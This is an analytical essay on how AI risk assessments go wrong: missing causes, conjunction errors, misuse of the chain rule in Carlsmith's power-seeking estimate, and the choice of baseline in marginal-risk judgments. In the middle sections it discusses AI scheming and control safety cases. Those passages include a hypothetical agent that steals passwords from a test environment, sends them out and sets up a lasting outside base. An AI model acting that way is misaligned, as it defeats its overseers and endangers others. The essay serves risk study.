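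Experienced garage mechanics did better, but they still underestimated the missing causes. They put about 6 cases under "all other problems" when they saw the full tree and about 22 when three branches were missing, but the second figure should have been about 44. Every mechanic knows that ignition systems fail, but these mechanics gave too little weight to causes that the diagram no longer showed.

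The way the tree divided up causes also affected people's estimates. When Fischhoff and his co-authors split one branch into two, people assigned more cases to the two halves together than to the undivided branch. An AI risk assessment with five headings for criminal misuse and one for "operational error" could therefore make misuse look more likely than it is, even if every statement in it is true.

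*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people overlook branches missing from a fault tree. Causes that the tree doesn't show may not come to mind (availability). People may file a missing cause under a branch that is still there, for instance by counting a worn ignition switch as an electrical problem and so as a battery problem (ambiguity). Or they may trust the tree, assuming that whoever drew it would have included anything important (credibility). Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was, and separately observed how people came up with causes and how they sorted them into categories. They found that availability was a broad problem, that ambiguity made it worse wherever the causes or categories were unclear, and that credibility explained none of the effect.

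A warning that the tree might be incomplete probably won't help much if the missing causes still don't come to mind. It would be a sensible remedy if people had trusted the tree too much.

We can infer little from these experiments about how large the error would be in an AI company. A mechanic soon finds out whether the ignition was at fault, but an AI safety team rarely gets such feedback, so I would not expect the team to do better for that reason. But the mechanics were judging somebody else's diagram, while a safety team can spend weeks extending its own. A board or regulator that reads the finished assessment is closer to the mechanics' position.

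### Forgetting alternative causes when predicting

People also leave causes out when nobody has handed them a list. The first section mentioned that they tend to neglect alternative causes when predicting an effect, though not when reasoning back from the effect to its cause. The psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman studied this by comparing people's judgments with a formula for what a prediction should be:

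P(effect | cause) = Wc + Wa − Wc × Wa

Wc, the power of the cause, is the probability that the effect occurs when the cause is present and no alternative cause is. Wa, the strength of the alternatives, is the probability that the effect occurs when the cause is absent. The formula assumes that the cause and its alternatives work independently and that either can produce the effect alone. Subtracting Wc × Wa avoids double-counting the cases in which both would have produced it.

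Suppose a company gives a coding agent access to its servers. Over the next year, there is a 30% chance that faulty code from the agent causes an outage (Wc = 0.3) and a 40% chance that an outage has some other cause, such as an employee giving the agent a password it should never have had (Wa = 0.4). If these are independent, the probability of an outage is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.58. A team that considers only faulty code will predict 0.3, about half the correct figure.

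The shortfall is Wa × (1 − Wc), which is never negative. Forgetting an alternative cause therefore makes predicted harm too low, unless another mistake, such as an inflated Wc, offsets it. The shortfall is largest when the cause under study is weak, which is a problem for safety teams because they often study routes that are individually unlikely. If Wc were 0.01 instead of 0.3, the forgotten routes would account for nearly the whole risk.

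(Both routes in this example run through the agent. If the 40% had been there before the company bought it, 0.58 would still be the right forecast of an outage, but it would overstate what the agent adds.)

In *Causal Asymmetry in Inductive Judgments*, Fernbach and Darlow (2009) tested whether people's predictions follow the formula. They asked 180 people, most of them recruited online, questions about 40 everyday cases, such as how likely a newborn baby is to be addicted to a drug if the mother is. Other participants estimated Wc and Wa for the same cases, which let Fernbach and Darlow calculate what the group should have predicted from its own beliefs. The formula gave an average of 0.81, but participants' predictions averaged 0.72. Wc alone matched their answers better than the full formula did, as if nothing but the stated cause could produce the effect. When participants reasoned the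 other way, from the baby's addiction to the mother's, their answers showed no such bias.

A gap of nine percentage points is modest, probably because most of the causes were strong and left the alternatives little to add. But the pattern appeared again in *Causal Conditional Reasoning and Conditional Likelihood* (2010), in which Fernbach and Darlow asked 95 students questions such as "John studied hard. How likely is it that he did well on the test?" Their predictions followed Wc, and the strength of the alternatives made no further difference. The students took slightly longer over backward judgments when the effect had many possible causes (6.32 seconds against 6.09), but not over predictions, as one would expect if they never considered the alternatives when predicting.

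Some experts make the same mistake in their own field, according to *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* (Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman, 2010). The paper reports two studies with undergraduates and one with medical professionals, who reasoned about mental illness. All three groups neglected alternative causes when predicting but not when diagnosing, and the work suggests that posing a question as a diagnosis may reduce the bias. The study with medical professionals bears most directly on AI safety teams because it tested trained people on their own subject, and it makes it hard to argue that expertise alone will protect a safety team.

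### Assessments that start from the model

Many assessments of advanced AI start by testing what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone build a weapon or break into a network. If the result crosses a threshold, the developer takes extra precautions. This gives the safety team something definite to measure before anyone has been hurt, but it also fixes in advance which routes to harm they examine.

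Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, covers three categories of risk: misuse, AI research and development, and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that these categories don't cover a person misusing a model that is also misaligned, or harm that follows from a plain mistake. DeepMind's researchers have discussed mistakes as a source of risk elsewhere, so they know about them, just as the mechanics knew about ignition faults.

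In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether a model's output is dangerous depends largely on circumstances the model has no information about. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text can be the same as that of an honest marketing email, and the danger lies in what the link leads to, so a model asked only to write the text can't distinguish the two. They would therefore put much of the defence outside the model, for example in the filters that scan incoming mail.

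In the hospital example, the ranking software misses 10% of deteriorating patients wherever it runs. Those misses injure nobody by the route described in the first section if a colleague checks every patient again, but the same software is dangerous on a ward without second checks. A test of the software alone would give the same result for both wards.

The software's error rate still matters, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument shows that a model's capabilities alone don't determine how much harm it will do. How often harm occurs through routes that require little capability is an empirical question.

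### What reported incidents can tell

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), Mia Hoffmann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) looked for routes to harm in records of real incidents. She used the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of more than 1,200 incidents. She derived six mechanisms of harm from over 200 of them, then checked the scheme against a random sample of 200.

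In three of the mechanisms, somebody intends the harm. *Harm by design* covers systems built to do damage, such as apps that turn ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes. *Misuse* means the user intends harm but the developer doesn't. *Attacks on AI systems* are cyberattacks that make a system misbehave. In the other three, the harm is unintended. *AI failures* are errors, malfunctions and bias, and *failures of human oversight* occur when people and machines working together fail. *Integration harm* results from putting a system into a particular setting, and it can occur even if the system works properly.

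A single incident can involve several mechanisms, as Hoffmann acknowledges. The injury in the hospital example involves both an AI failure and an oversight failure. Each mechanism calls for different precautions. Better security can reduce misuse and attacks, but it doesn't address integration harm, and performance tests won't make a tired reviewer more attentive. Reported real-world harm from AI agents has rarely involved an attacker, so an assessment that considered only hostile outsiders would have missed most of it.

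Hoffmann concludes that, to date, the risk of harm correlates only weakly with a model's capabilities. Many of the incidents involved systems built for one narrow task. Naver, Coupang and Amazon India, for example, have been accused of rigging their marketplaces' search and recommendation algorithms to favour their own products, which doesn't require an advanced model. Yet many policies treat a model's broad capability, or the computing power used to train it, as a guide to how much harm it may do.

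But the database can't really establish a correlation. It depends on journalists, who prefer striking stories. Hoffmann suspects they underreport integration harm in particular. The database also mostly omits harm that builds up without a distinct incident, such as damage to education from relying too much on AI.

Another difficulty is that the database counts harms but not deployments. If narrow systems cause 90 reported incidents and powerful general ones cause 10, but narrow systems are 100 times as common, each powerful system is about 11 times as likely to cause an incident as a narrow one. Counting incidents also gives a rigged search result the same weight as a disaster, while developers set capability thresholds mainly to prevent harms so severe that the database may not contain one yet. The words "to date" also matter because the pattern may change. When OpenAI's models broke into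 Hugging Face in July 2026, they needed hacking skills that a weak model would have lacked.

Hoffmann's more modest finding, that many routes to harm require little capability, holds despite these objections. Biased reporting can distort how common those routes look, but the incidents still happened. A regulator who examined only the most capable models would leave those routes open.

### The case for testing one capability

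Defenders of capability tests have a good reply. If every route to a harm requires a certain capability, a model that lacks it can't cause the harm by any route, including routes nobody has thought of. Similarly, an archive that fills its storeroom with nitrogen can prevent fires without listing everything that could start one. In the formula, removing the capability would reduce both Wc and Wa to zero, so the argument wouldn't depend on a complete list of routes.

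It would depend on the word "every", and in 2025 DeepMind published an argument that put this to the test. It was a *safety case*, a structured argument with supporting evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The system was the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, and the worry was *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. As Barrett and colleagues describe it, the argument ran as follows:

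- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic *situational awareness*, roughly an understanding of what it is and of the circumstances it is operating in.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.
- So it can't cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

The logic is valid. If severe harm requires both abilities, an AI that lacks either one can't cause it. DeepMind's tests could in principle show that an AI lacks one of the abilities, but they can't show that severe harm requires both. To argue that it requires stealth, DeepMind relied mainly on a comparison with its employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues regard this as an intuitive analogy with little evidence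 behind it.

Their team of six spent about four person-months on the review and drew up its own routes to harm. In one imagined case, an engineer lets a coding agent work on systems close to Google's live services, and the agent changes some settings, including the limits on how much traffic a service accepts. Its summary of the change sounds reasonable, the automated checks pass, and a human reviewer approves it without noticing that an outage has become more likely. Then an ordinary rise in traffic causes an outage, which spreads through Google's cloud service to payment companies, airlines and hospitals.

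The agent in this story only has to be able to write and change code. It has no hidden aim and doesn't evade anyone. Barrett and colleagues also imagine a security tool that introduces a new weakness while repairing an old one. Again, they judge stealth and situational awareness to be helpful but unnecessary. In another of their routes to harm, staff hand over more and more work to a well-behaved model until nobody understands the systems well enough to notice when something goes wrong.

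One of the review's cases is less persuasive. A researcher runs an agent in a poorly isolated test environment, and the agent gathers passwords, sends them to an outside location and sets up a lasting base there. The review lists only hacking skill and long-term planning as necessary, but it is hard to picture an agent doing all that without some grasp of its own situation.

Two real accidents support the review's position, although neither involved a modern AI model. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses in the billions. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Nobody hid anything in either case. A harmful change went through a privileged channel, and the usual controls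 failed to stop it. (The reviewers set their own threshold for severe harm at $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, so on the money alone Knight Capital falls short of it.)

DeepMind could answer that accidents don't show how easy deliberate sabotage would be. CrowdStrike's staff weren't trying to crash anything, so their colleagues had no harmful intent to detect. A model trying to cause an outage would have to make a harmful change look harmless, which may take the stealth that DeepMind tested for. I think this is a fair answer about sabotage. But it doesn't rule out accidental routes to harm, and the employees in DeepMind's comparison can evidently cause severe harm under ordinary oversight.

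Whether the imagined outage is a counterexample therefore depends on what the safety case was meant to prove. Its text mostly discusses severe harm *via scheming*, which is covert by definition and so almost bound to require some stealth, though not necessarily as much as the most skilled humans have. But the conclusion in DeepMind's diagram is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, with no mention of scheming. The reviewers took this broad wording to be intentional, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. Since a misaligned model can also make an honest mistake in a settings file, the outage is a counterexample to this broad conclusion, though it would fall outside one limited to scheming.

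A deployed system can also have a capability that the model alone lacks. A model that couldn't work out its own circumstances may find them described in its instructions, in documents it retrieves or in notes from earlier sessions. Software that lets it take many steps in a row may combine actions that each look innocent into a harmful sequence. Barrett and colleagues divide the deployed system into eleven components, including its memory, tools, access controls and human reviewers, and note that DeepMind tested only the model at its core. This is Narayanan and Kapoor's objection again, but DeepMind could answer this version by testing the whole system.

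The review also has weaknesses. The team brainstormed its routes to harm as a group, and it judged the employee-error cases "moderately plausible" without measuring how likely they are. Nobody has demonstrated the imagined outage. DeepMind's abstract says the model is *almost certainly incapable* of causing severe harm, and the reviewers can't refute that without showing that their routes aren't negligibly rare. A single credible route would be enough if the abstract had said the model *could not* cause such harm. DeepMind had also identified several of the problems itself, such as the possibility that a model acts too fast for its overseers.

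The defenders' reply works if the capability is basic enough. The imagined outage and the faulty security repair both require a model that can write or change code, so a model that couldn't do either wouldn't cause them. But nobody would buy such a model as a coding agent. Even situational awareness, as Barrett and colleagues note, makes a model more useful, and developers are working to increase it. Customers often pay for the same capabilities that the most routes require, so a developer can seldom rule out those routes by showing that its product lacks those capabilities.

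## Getting the probability of a long chain wrong

Once a safety team has listed the routes to harm, it has to estimate how likely each one is, and most routes have several steps. People who hear the chain as a story may judge it more likely than its final outcome alone. The opposite error comes from splitting the chain into steps, estimating a probability for each and multiplying them, which can make almost any harm look negligible.

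### The invasion of Poland

A chain of events can't be more probable than any one of its links. Whenever A and B both happen, B happens, so P(A and B) can't exceed P(B). The *conjunction fallacy* is judging A and B together to be more probable than B alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found it among professional forecasters.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated how likely it was that both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year. Everyone answered on a nine-point scale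 from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

Forecasters' average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension of relations alone and 0.47% for the suspension together with an invasion of Poland. The combined estimate was more than three times as high, although an invasion was only one of the ways in which relations could have broken down. A question about American oil consumption gave a smaller gap in the same direction. Forecasters put the probability of a 30% drop in consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of the same drop along with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%.

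Tversky and Kahneman think the causal link between the events is responsible. People can easily judge how likely a break in relations would be *given* an invasion, and that probability is fairly high. This raises their estimate of the probability that both events will happen, even though they don't deliberately answer the easier question.

An experiment supports the explanation. Of 115 undergraduates, 58% thought that a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to both have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the question was instead about one man having had a heart attack and an unrelated man being over 55, only 29% of another group made the error.

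Adding a motive can have the same effect. Students read about a smuggler under police investigation and ranked possible findings by how likely they were. Those given "killed one of his employees" ranked it lower than other students ranked the finding that he had killed one to stop him talking to the police. Anyone investigating an AI incident should probably be wary of this, because "the agent deleted the logs to hide its mistake" is a more satisfying account than "the agent deleted the logs" but is less likely to be true.

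### Did the forecasters make a mistake?

Critics have argued that participants in such experiments simply misunderstand the question. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". But a student who sees both statements may reasonably take the shorter one to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist.

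Tversky and Kahneman answered with a bet that didn't mention probability, so students couldn't go wrong by misreading the word. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and students won $25 if the sequence of colours they had chosen turned up within 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with a green in front, which can't turn up unless the shorter one does too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence, apparently because its mix of colours looked more like what the die would produce.

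Another objection concerns how the questions are worded. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* reviews a 1996 dispute in which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that the conjunction fallacy and several other biases disappear if researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins sympathizes with Gigerenzer's research programme but much less with his wish to discredit the earlier findings. If Gigerenzer is right, safety teams could avoid the fallacy by asking in how many of 1,000 similar deployments a chain would run to its end. This is less helpful for an event that has no obvious set of similar cases, such as a break between two superpowers.

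Each forecaster saw only one version of the Polish question. This kept them from misreading the short statement by contrast with the long one, but it also weakens the test, because no forecaster contradicted themselves. Those who saw only the suspension may not have thought of Poland. In that case 0.14% was too low, and 0.47% may have been a sensible answer from people who had just been given a plausible cause. Tversky and Kahneman accept part of this. In a similar test, 245 students put the probability of a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2%, and that of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%. Their paper describes the earthquake as a reminder of how such a flood could happen.

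The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which one was wrong. Neither event happened in 1983, as either average would lead one to expect. Part of the gap may come from people overlooking routes that aren't listed, as they also do with fault trees. Whichever average was wrong, a safety team should estimate how likely a scenario's final event is by any route before judging the scenario, and then give the whole scenario no higher probability.

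These forecasters resemble AI researchers and officials more closely than students do, and their experience with scenarios evidently didn't prevent the error. The size of the effect is less certain because they gave quick answers about very unlikely events, on a scale where 0.1% and 0.5% were adjacent options, and the gap between the groups was only about one step.

### Multiplying steps and counting routes

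Tversky and Kahneman also warn that reasoning from scenarios makes an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. If a plan has six steps and each works with probability 0.8, the whole plan works with probability 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. If a system can fail by five independent routes, each with probability 0.1, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. The failure is more likely than the success, even though each step is likely to work and each route to failure is unlikely.

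The general formula for a series of steps is the *chain rule*:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

Each factor after the first is the probability of a step *given that all the earlier steps have happened*. With these conditional probabilities, the rule holds for any chain. Multiplying the unconditional probabilities P(A₁) × P(A₂) × … × P(Aₙ) gives the same answer if the steps are independent, but usually gives a different one if they aren't.

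The figure of 0.26 therefore assumes that the steps of the plan are independent. If all six succeeded exactly when one manager turned up, the plan would succeed with probability 0.8. With separate routes, the same kind of dependence lowers the probability that at least one occurs. If a single faulty power supply caused all five failures, they would occur together, and the probability of at least one would fall from 0.41 to 0.1.

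### Busy nights at the hospital

In the hospital example, harm follows when the software misses a deteriorating patient, the nurse doesn't overrule it and no one does a second check. If these three failures are independent, 2% of deteriorating patients are harmed (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02).

Now suppose that half of all nights are busy, and that deteriorating patients are split equally between busy and calm nights. The software performs the same on both kinds of night, but the staff's performance differs between them.

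| | Software misses the patient | Nurse fails to overrule | No second check | Patient harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy nights | 10% | 80% | 70% | 5.6% |
| Calm nights | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0.2% |
| All nights | 10% | 50% | 40% | 2.9% |

The three failures are as common as before, but the rate of harm has risen from 2.0% to 2.9%. The busy night is a *common cause*, a condition that makes several steps of a chain more likely at once. It makes the nurse more likely to fail and the second check more likely to be missing, so the two safeguards tend to fail for the same patients.

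The chain rule gives the right answer if the hospital uses the probability of the last step given the earlier ones. When a nurse has failed to overrule a miss, the night is probably a busy one (80% of such failures happen on busy nights). The probability that there is also no second check is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58, and the probability of the whole chain is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.029. An analyst who looked up how often second checks are missing on the ward would find 40%, which is accurate for the ward overall but too low for cases where a nurse has already failed to overrule a miss.

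Dependence between steps can also reduce harm. If the hospital assigned its spare staff to busy nights, so that checks were missing for only 10% of patients on those nights and 70% on calm nights, the average would still be 40%, but harm would fall to 1.1%. The three averages alone are compatible with any level of harm from zero, if all three failures never occur together, to 10%, if the other two failures occur every time the software misses.

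Knowing the common cause also changes when the hospital should add checks, because about 97% of the harm in the table happens on busy nights. Suppose the hospital can add enough checks to cut the overall rate of missing checks from 40% to 35%. Adding them on calm nights lowers the rate of harm only from 2.9% to 2.8%, while adding the same number on busy nights lowers it to 2.5%.

According to Touzet and colleagues, published attempts to quantify AI risks tend to leave out the dependencies between the probabilities of different events. They recommend basing the estimates on the causal links between the steps. Tools for this include Bayesian networks and structured expert elicitation.

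AI systems may be especially prone to failures that share a cause. A company might have one language model write code, another copy of it review the code, and a third watch for suspicious behaviour. If each catches 90% of dangerous errors, someone who multiplies the failure rates will conclude that only one in 1,000 gets through. But three copies of one model probably miss some of the same errors, so an error that the first copy can't recognize may well get past the other two.

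### Six premises about power-seeking AI

The best-known chain of probabilities in AI safety comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the probability that, by 2070, humans will lose control of advanced AI systems that seek power, and that this will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. These systems would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They would also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

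He broke the question into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
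| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would raise it by perhaps a percentage point or two to allow for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He also asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. Using the lowest and highest values he found reasonable, he got results from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he said his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

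A product of six numbers is very sensitive to small errors in the same direction. If Carlsmith had made the probability of each of the first five premises ten percentage points higher, he would have arrived at 12%, and few readers would have found 75% odd in place of 65%.

He anticipated three of the problems. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case every extra premise lowers the final probability. And the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false, which makes the product a lower bound. To guard against the first two problems, he restated the argument with three premises and again got about 5%. This is weak reassurance, since he was already used to the six-premise version and tried to keep his answers consistent.

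### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejects this way of estimating probabilities altogether. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, explains the objection with a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the other two, while prediction markets put the chance at 75%.

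According to the entry, 2% may have been a fair estimate in 2015, but Silver wrongly assumed that a Trump who had already won four times would still have only an even chance at each remaining stage. Silver certainly knew that he needed conditional probabilities, but it is hard to revise beliefs about a candidate as much for an imagined victory as for a real one. Silver's last stage also wasn't necessary, because Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention.

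Nate Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, applies the objection to Carlsmith's own estimate. Soares argues that someone trying to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will give each a probability near one half, so the total will come out near 1/2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares suspects that the number of premises largely determined Carlsmith's answer.

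Soares also thinks the later premises should be close to certain once the earlier ones are true, because whatever made the earlier ones true is probably still at work. Carlsmith had put only 40% on the step from a trillion dollars of damage to the loss of all human power. Soares thinks people are unlikely to build an AI system that could do the first but not the second, since its abilities would have to fall within a narrow range. Carlsmith replied that he had been considering revising that premise for roughly this reason. Doubling its probability to 80% would by itself raise his overall estimate to about 10%.

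Soares also objects that Carlsmith multiplied only the probabilities of the conditions for catastrophe. One could equally say that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers handle it competently. Soares assigns these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, as an illustration and not as his own view. Multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival, so the same method can make survival look unlikely instead of catastrophe.

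Carlsmith replied that not every chain is equally artificial. "You will win the lottery, and then lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you" needs several unlikely things to happen, so anyone judging it should multiply their probabilities. Other arguments have fewer separate parts, and the skill lies in dividing each one where it naturally divides. He doubted that survival needs all three of Soares's conditions, because there is surely some chance of surviving with less than 20 years to prepare. He also said that if a common cause links the premises, a good argument should make that cause a separate premise. In Trump's case, it might have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner.

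Carlsmith's case for the method is stronger than Yudkowsky's case that it is a "doomed methodology". The chain rule is a theorem, and at the hospital it gives exactly the right answer when the analyst uses the right conditional probabilities. A claim still depends on its steps when nobody spells them out, and as Carlsmith points out, a direct guess at the conclusion can hide how many things have to go wrong. The Trump forecast is also a single case, and it became famous because it failed. By March, market prices reflected Trump's delegate count and much else, so the way Silver divided the question doesn't explain the whole gap between 25% and 75%.

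Soares is right about how people misuse the rule. The mistake he describes with later steps is the same one as in the hospital example, where 0.4 was used instead of 0.58. Carlsmith's second thoughts about the fifth premise suggest that even a careful author who has warned readers about this mistake can make it. Soares's demand that both sides get the same treatment is also fair, because dividing things up can inflate a total too, as it did when a branch of the fault tree was split. An analyst can therefore lower a risk estimate by listing more steps, or raise it by listing more routes, without learning anything new about the risk.

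But the number of premises can't explain most of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith. Soares made quick estimates for both versions of Carlsmith's argument and got 77% with three premises and 69% with six. That is a difference of 8 percentage points, while he and Carlsmith were more than 60 apart. The larger gap comes mainly from their different beliefs about AI. Carlsmith put the third and fifth premises at 40% each, and Soares put them at 90% and 95%. Replacing only those two numbers with Soares's raises Carlsmith's 5% to 27%, though the comparison is rough because Soares had a slightly different kind of AI system in mind. Writing the steps down let people see where the two disagreed, which is perhaps a better reason to do it than the final 5%.

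### Checking a chain

When multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives a small number, a reader can check whether each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, whether the total includes other routes to the same harm, and whether any steps share a common cause.

Suppose a company estimates the risk that its coding agent will permanently destroy customer data within a year. The agent has to issue a destructive command (5%), an employee has to approve it (10%), and the backup has to fail (2%). The company multiplies these probabilities and reports a risk of 0.01%.

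The 2% is the rate at which backups fail on an ordinary day, but the company needs the rate after the agent has run a destructive command. That rate could be higher because the agent's password also gives it access to the backups. If the backup is then useless half the time, the risk is 0.25%, 25 times the reported figure. The company has also counted only one route to the harm. For example, an employee might give the agent a password that lets it skip the approval step. With three more independent routes as likely as the first, the total risk is about 1%.

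A common cause may still be missing. During a major outage, the agent is more likely to try something drastic and a tired engineer is more likely to approve it without reading it. The company should estimate the risk separately for outages and ordinary days, as in the hospital table, and combine the two estimates only at the end.

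## Comparing with the wrong alternative

Even a correct estimate of how often a chain of failures ends in harm doesn't show whether an AI system made things better or worse. That requires comparing the harm that occurred with the baseline, which is the harm that would have occurred without the system. Investigators can count the harm that occurred, but they have to estimate the baseline. If they forget it or estimate it carelessly, they can even conclude that a system reduced harm when it increased it, or the reverse.

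### A part in every injury

In the hospital example, 2.9% of deteriorating patients come to harm with the software, once the calculation allows for busy nights. Suppose 4% would come to harm if the nurses worked without the software and decided for themselves whom to see first. The software's effect is then −1.1 percentage points, or 11 fewer patients harmed per 1,000 who deteriorate.

But the software missed all 29 of those patients. Patients on this ward are harmed only when there is a miss, so an investigator who opens any of the 29 files will find one and can correctly call it a but-for cause. A newspaper could truthfully report that the software had failed in 100% of the injury cases.

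Both statements are true because they compare the injuries with different alternatives. The investigator asks what would have happened if the software had ranked this patient correctly. The hospital's 4% figure is for a ward with no ranking. A correct ranking would have saved all 29 patients, but removing the software would not have produced a correct ranking.

The investigator's comparison is the right one for deciding what to repair. Halving the software's misses would halve the harm, which matters even though the ward is already safer than it was. To decide whether to keep the software, the hospital needs the comparison with 4%. If the board switched the software off because of the 29 files, 11 more patients in every 1,000 would be injured.

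A family can't learn from either comparison whether the software harmed their father. Some of the 29 might also have been harmed without it. If all 29 would have been, the software harmed nobody and spared 11 patients. If none would have been, it harmed 29 and spared 40. The two rates are compatible with both extremes and everything in between, for the same reason that survival rates couldn't distinguish the two treatments in the first section.

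The 4% also describes the ward as it was, which isn't the only thing the hospital could have had instead. If the money spent on software would have paid for enough second checks to bring harm down to 2%, buying the software was a mistake, although it reduced harm. A supplier will naturally prefer the comparison with the old ward. (The comparison also leaves out effects that grow over time, such as nurses getting out of practice.)

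### Marginal risk

The same question comes up when people worry about misuse. Someone may learn how to commit a crime from a language model, but they may also learn it in a library. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) therefore proposes judging models by their *marginal risk*, the risk they add to that of existing tools and practices. The paper is about *open* models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download and the developer can't take back.

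Their method has six steps. One of the threats they worked through is sexual images of real people, altered without those people's consent:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out. Here it is mostly individuals who make pictures of people they know or of public figures.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to make over 100,000 sexualized images of women.
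3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit organization coordinates removals between them.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users can adapt an open model to depict one specific person, and once somebody shares the adapted model, people without any skill can use it. There had already been several real incidents.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. The models run on a phone or laptop, so recalling them is hopeless, but platforms and police can go after the specially adapted ones.
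6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. One is that people will go on misusing the models already released, however safe future ones are.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerably to this risk. They judged the marginal risk to be low for software that searches for security weaknesses, because attackers and defenders had both used automated tools for years and no criminals were known to have succeeded with an open model. That judgment concerned the models of early 2024 and rested partly on an absence of evidence. OpenAI's models were not open when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026, so the break-in doesn't refute the judgment, but it suggests that such judgments soon need repeating.

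When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps, they found six of the studies incomplete. They add that these six are insufficient to show that open models increase the risk, though this doesn't make them wrong. A low marginal risk also isn't enough to justify releasing a model, because the method doesn't weigh risks against benefits and misses any route to harm that nobody has thought to list.

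The fourth step also allows for more than one baseline. An open model may add little to what a web search offers and still be much more dangerous than the same model kept behind a company's filters, though perhaps not if the filters are easy to evade. Two people who disagree about the marginal risk of a release could be using different baselines.

### Many small increases

A more serious objection is that the baseline rises with each release. Suppose that every new model makes a certain kind of attack 10% more likely than it was with the models already available. Each developer compares its model with the existing ones, finds a small increase and releases it. After 20 releases, the attack is about 6.7 times (1.1²⁰) as likely as it was at the start, although no developer approved an increase of more than 10%.

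The problem is worse when several companies act at once. If five companies release equally capable models in the same month, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because an attacker would use one of the other four. The marginal risk of each model is zero, even though the five together may account for all of the added risk. The models are alternative causes, like the drone and the rebels, either of which would have destroyed the refugee camp.

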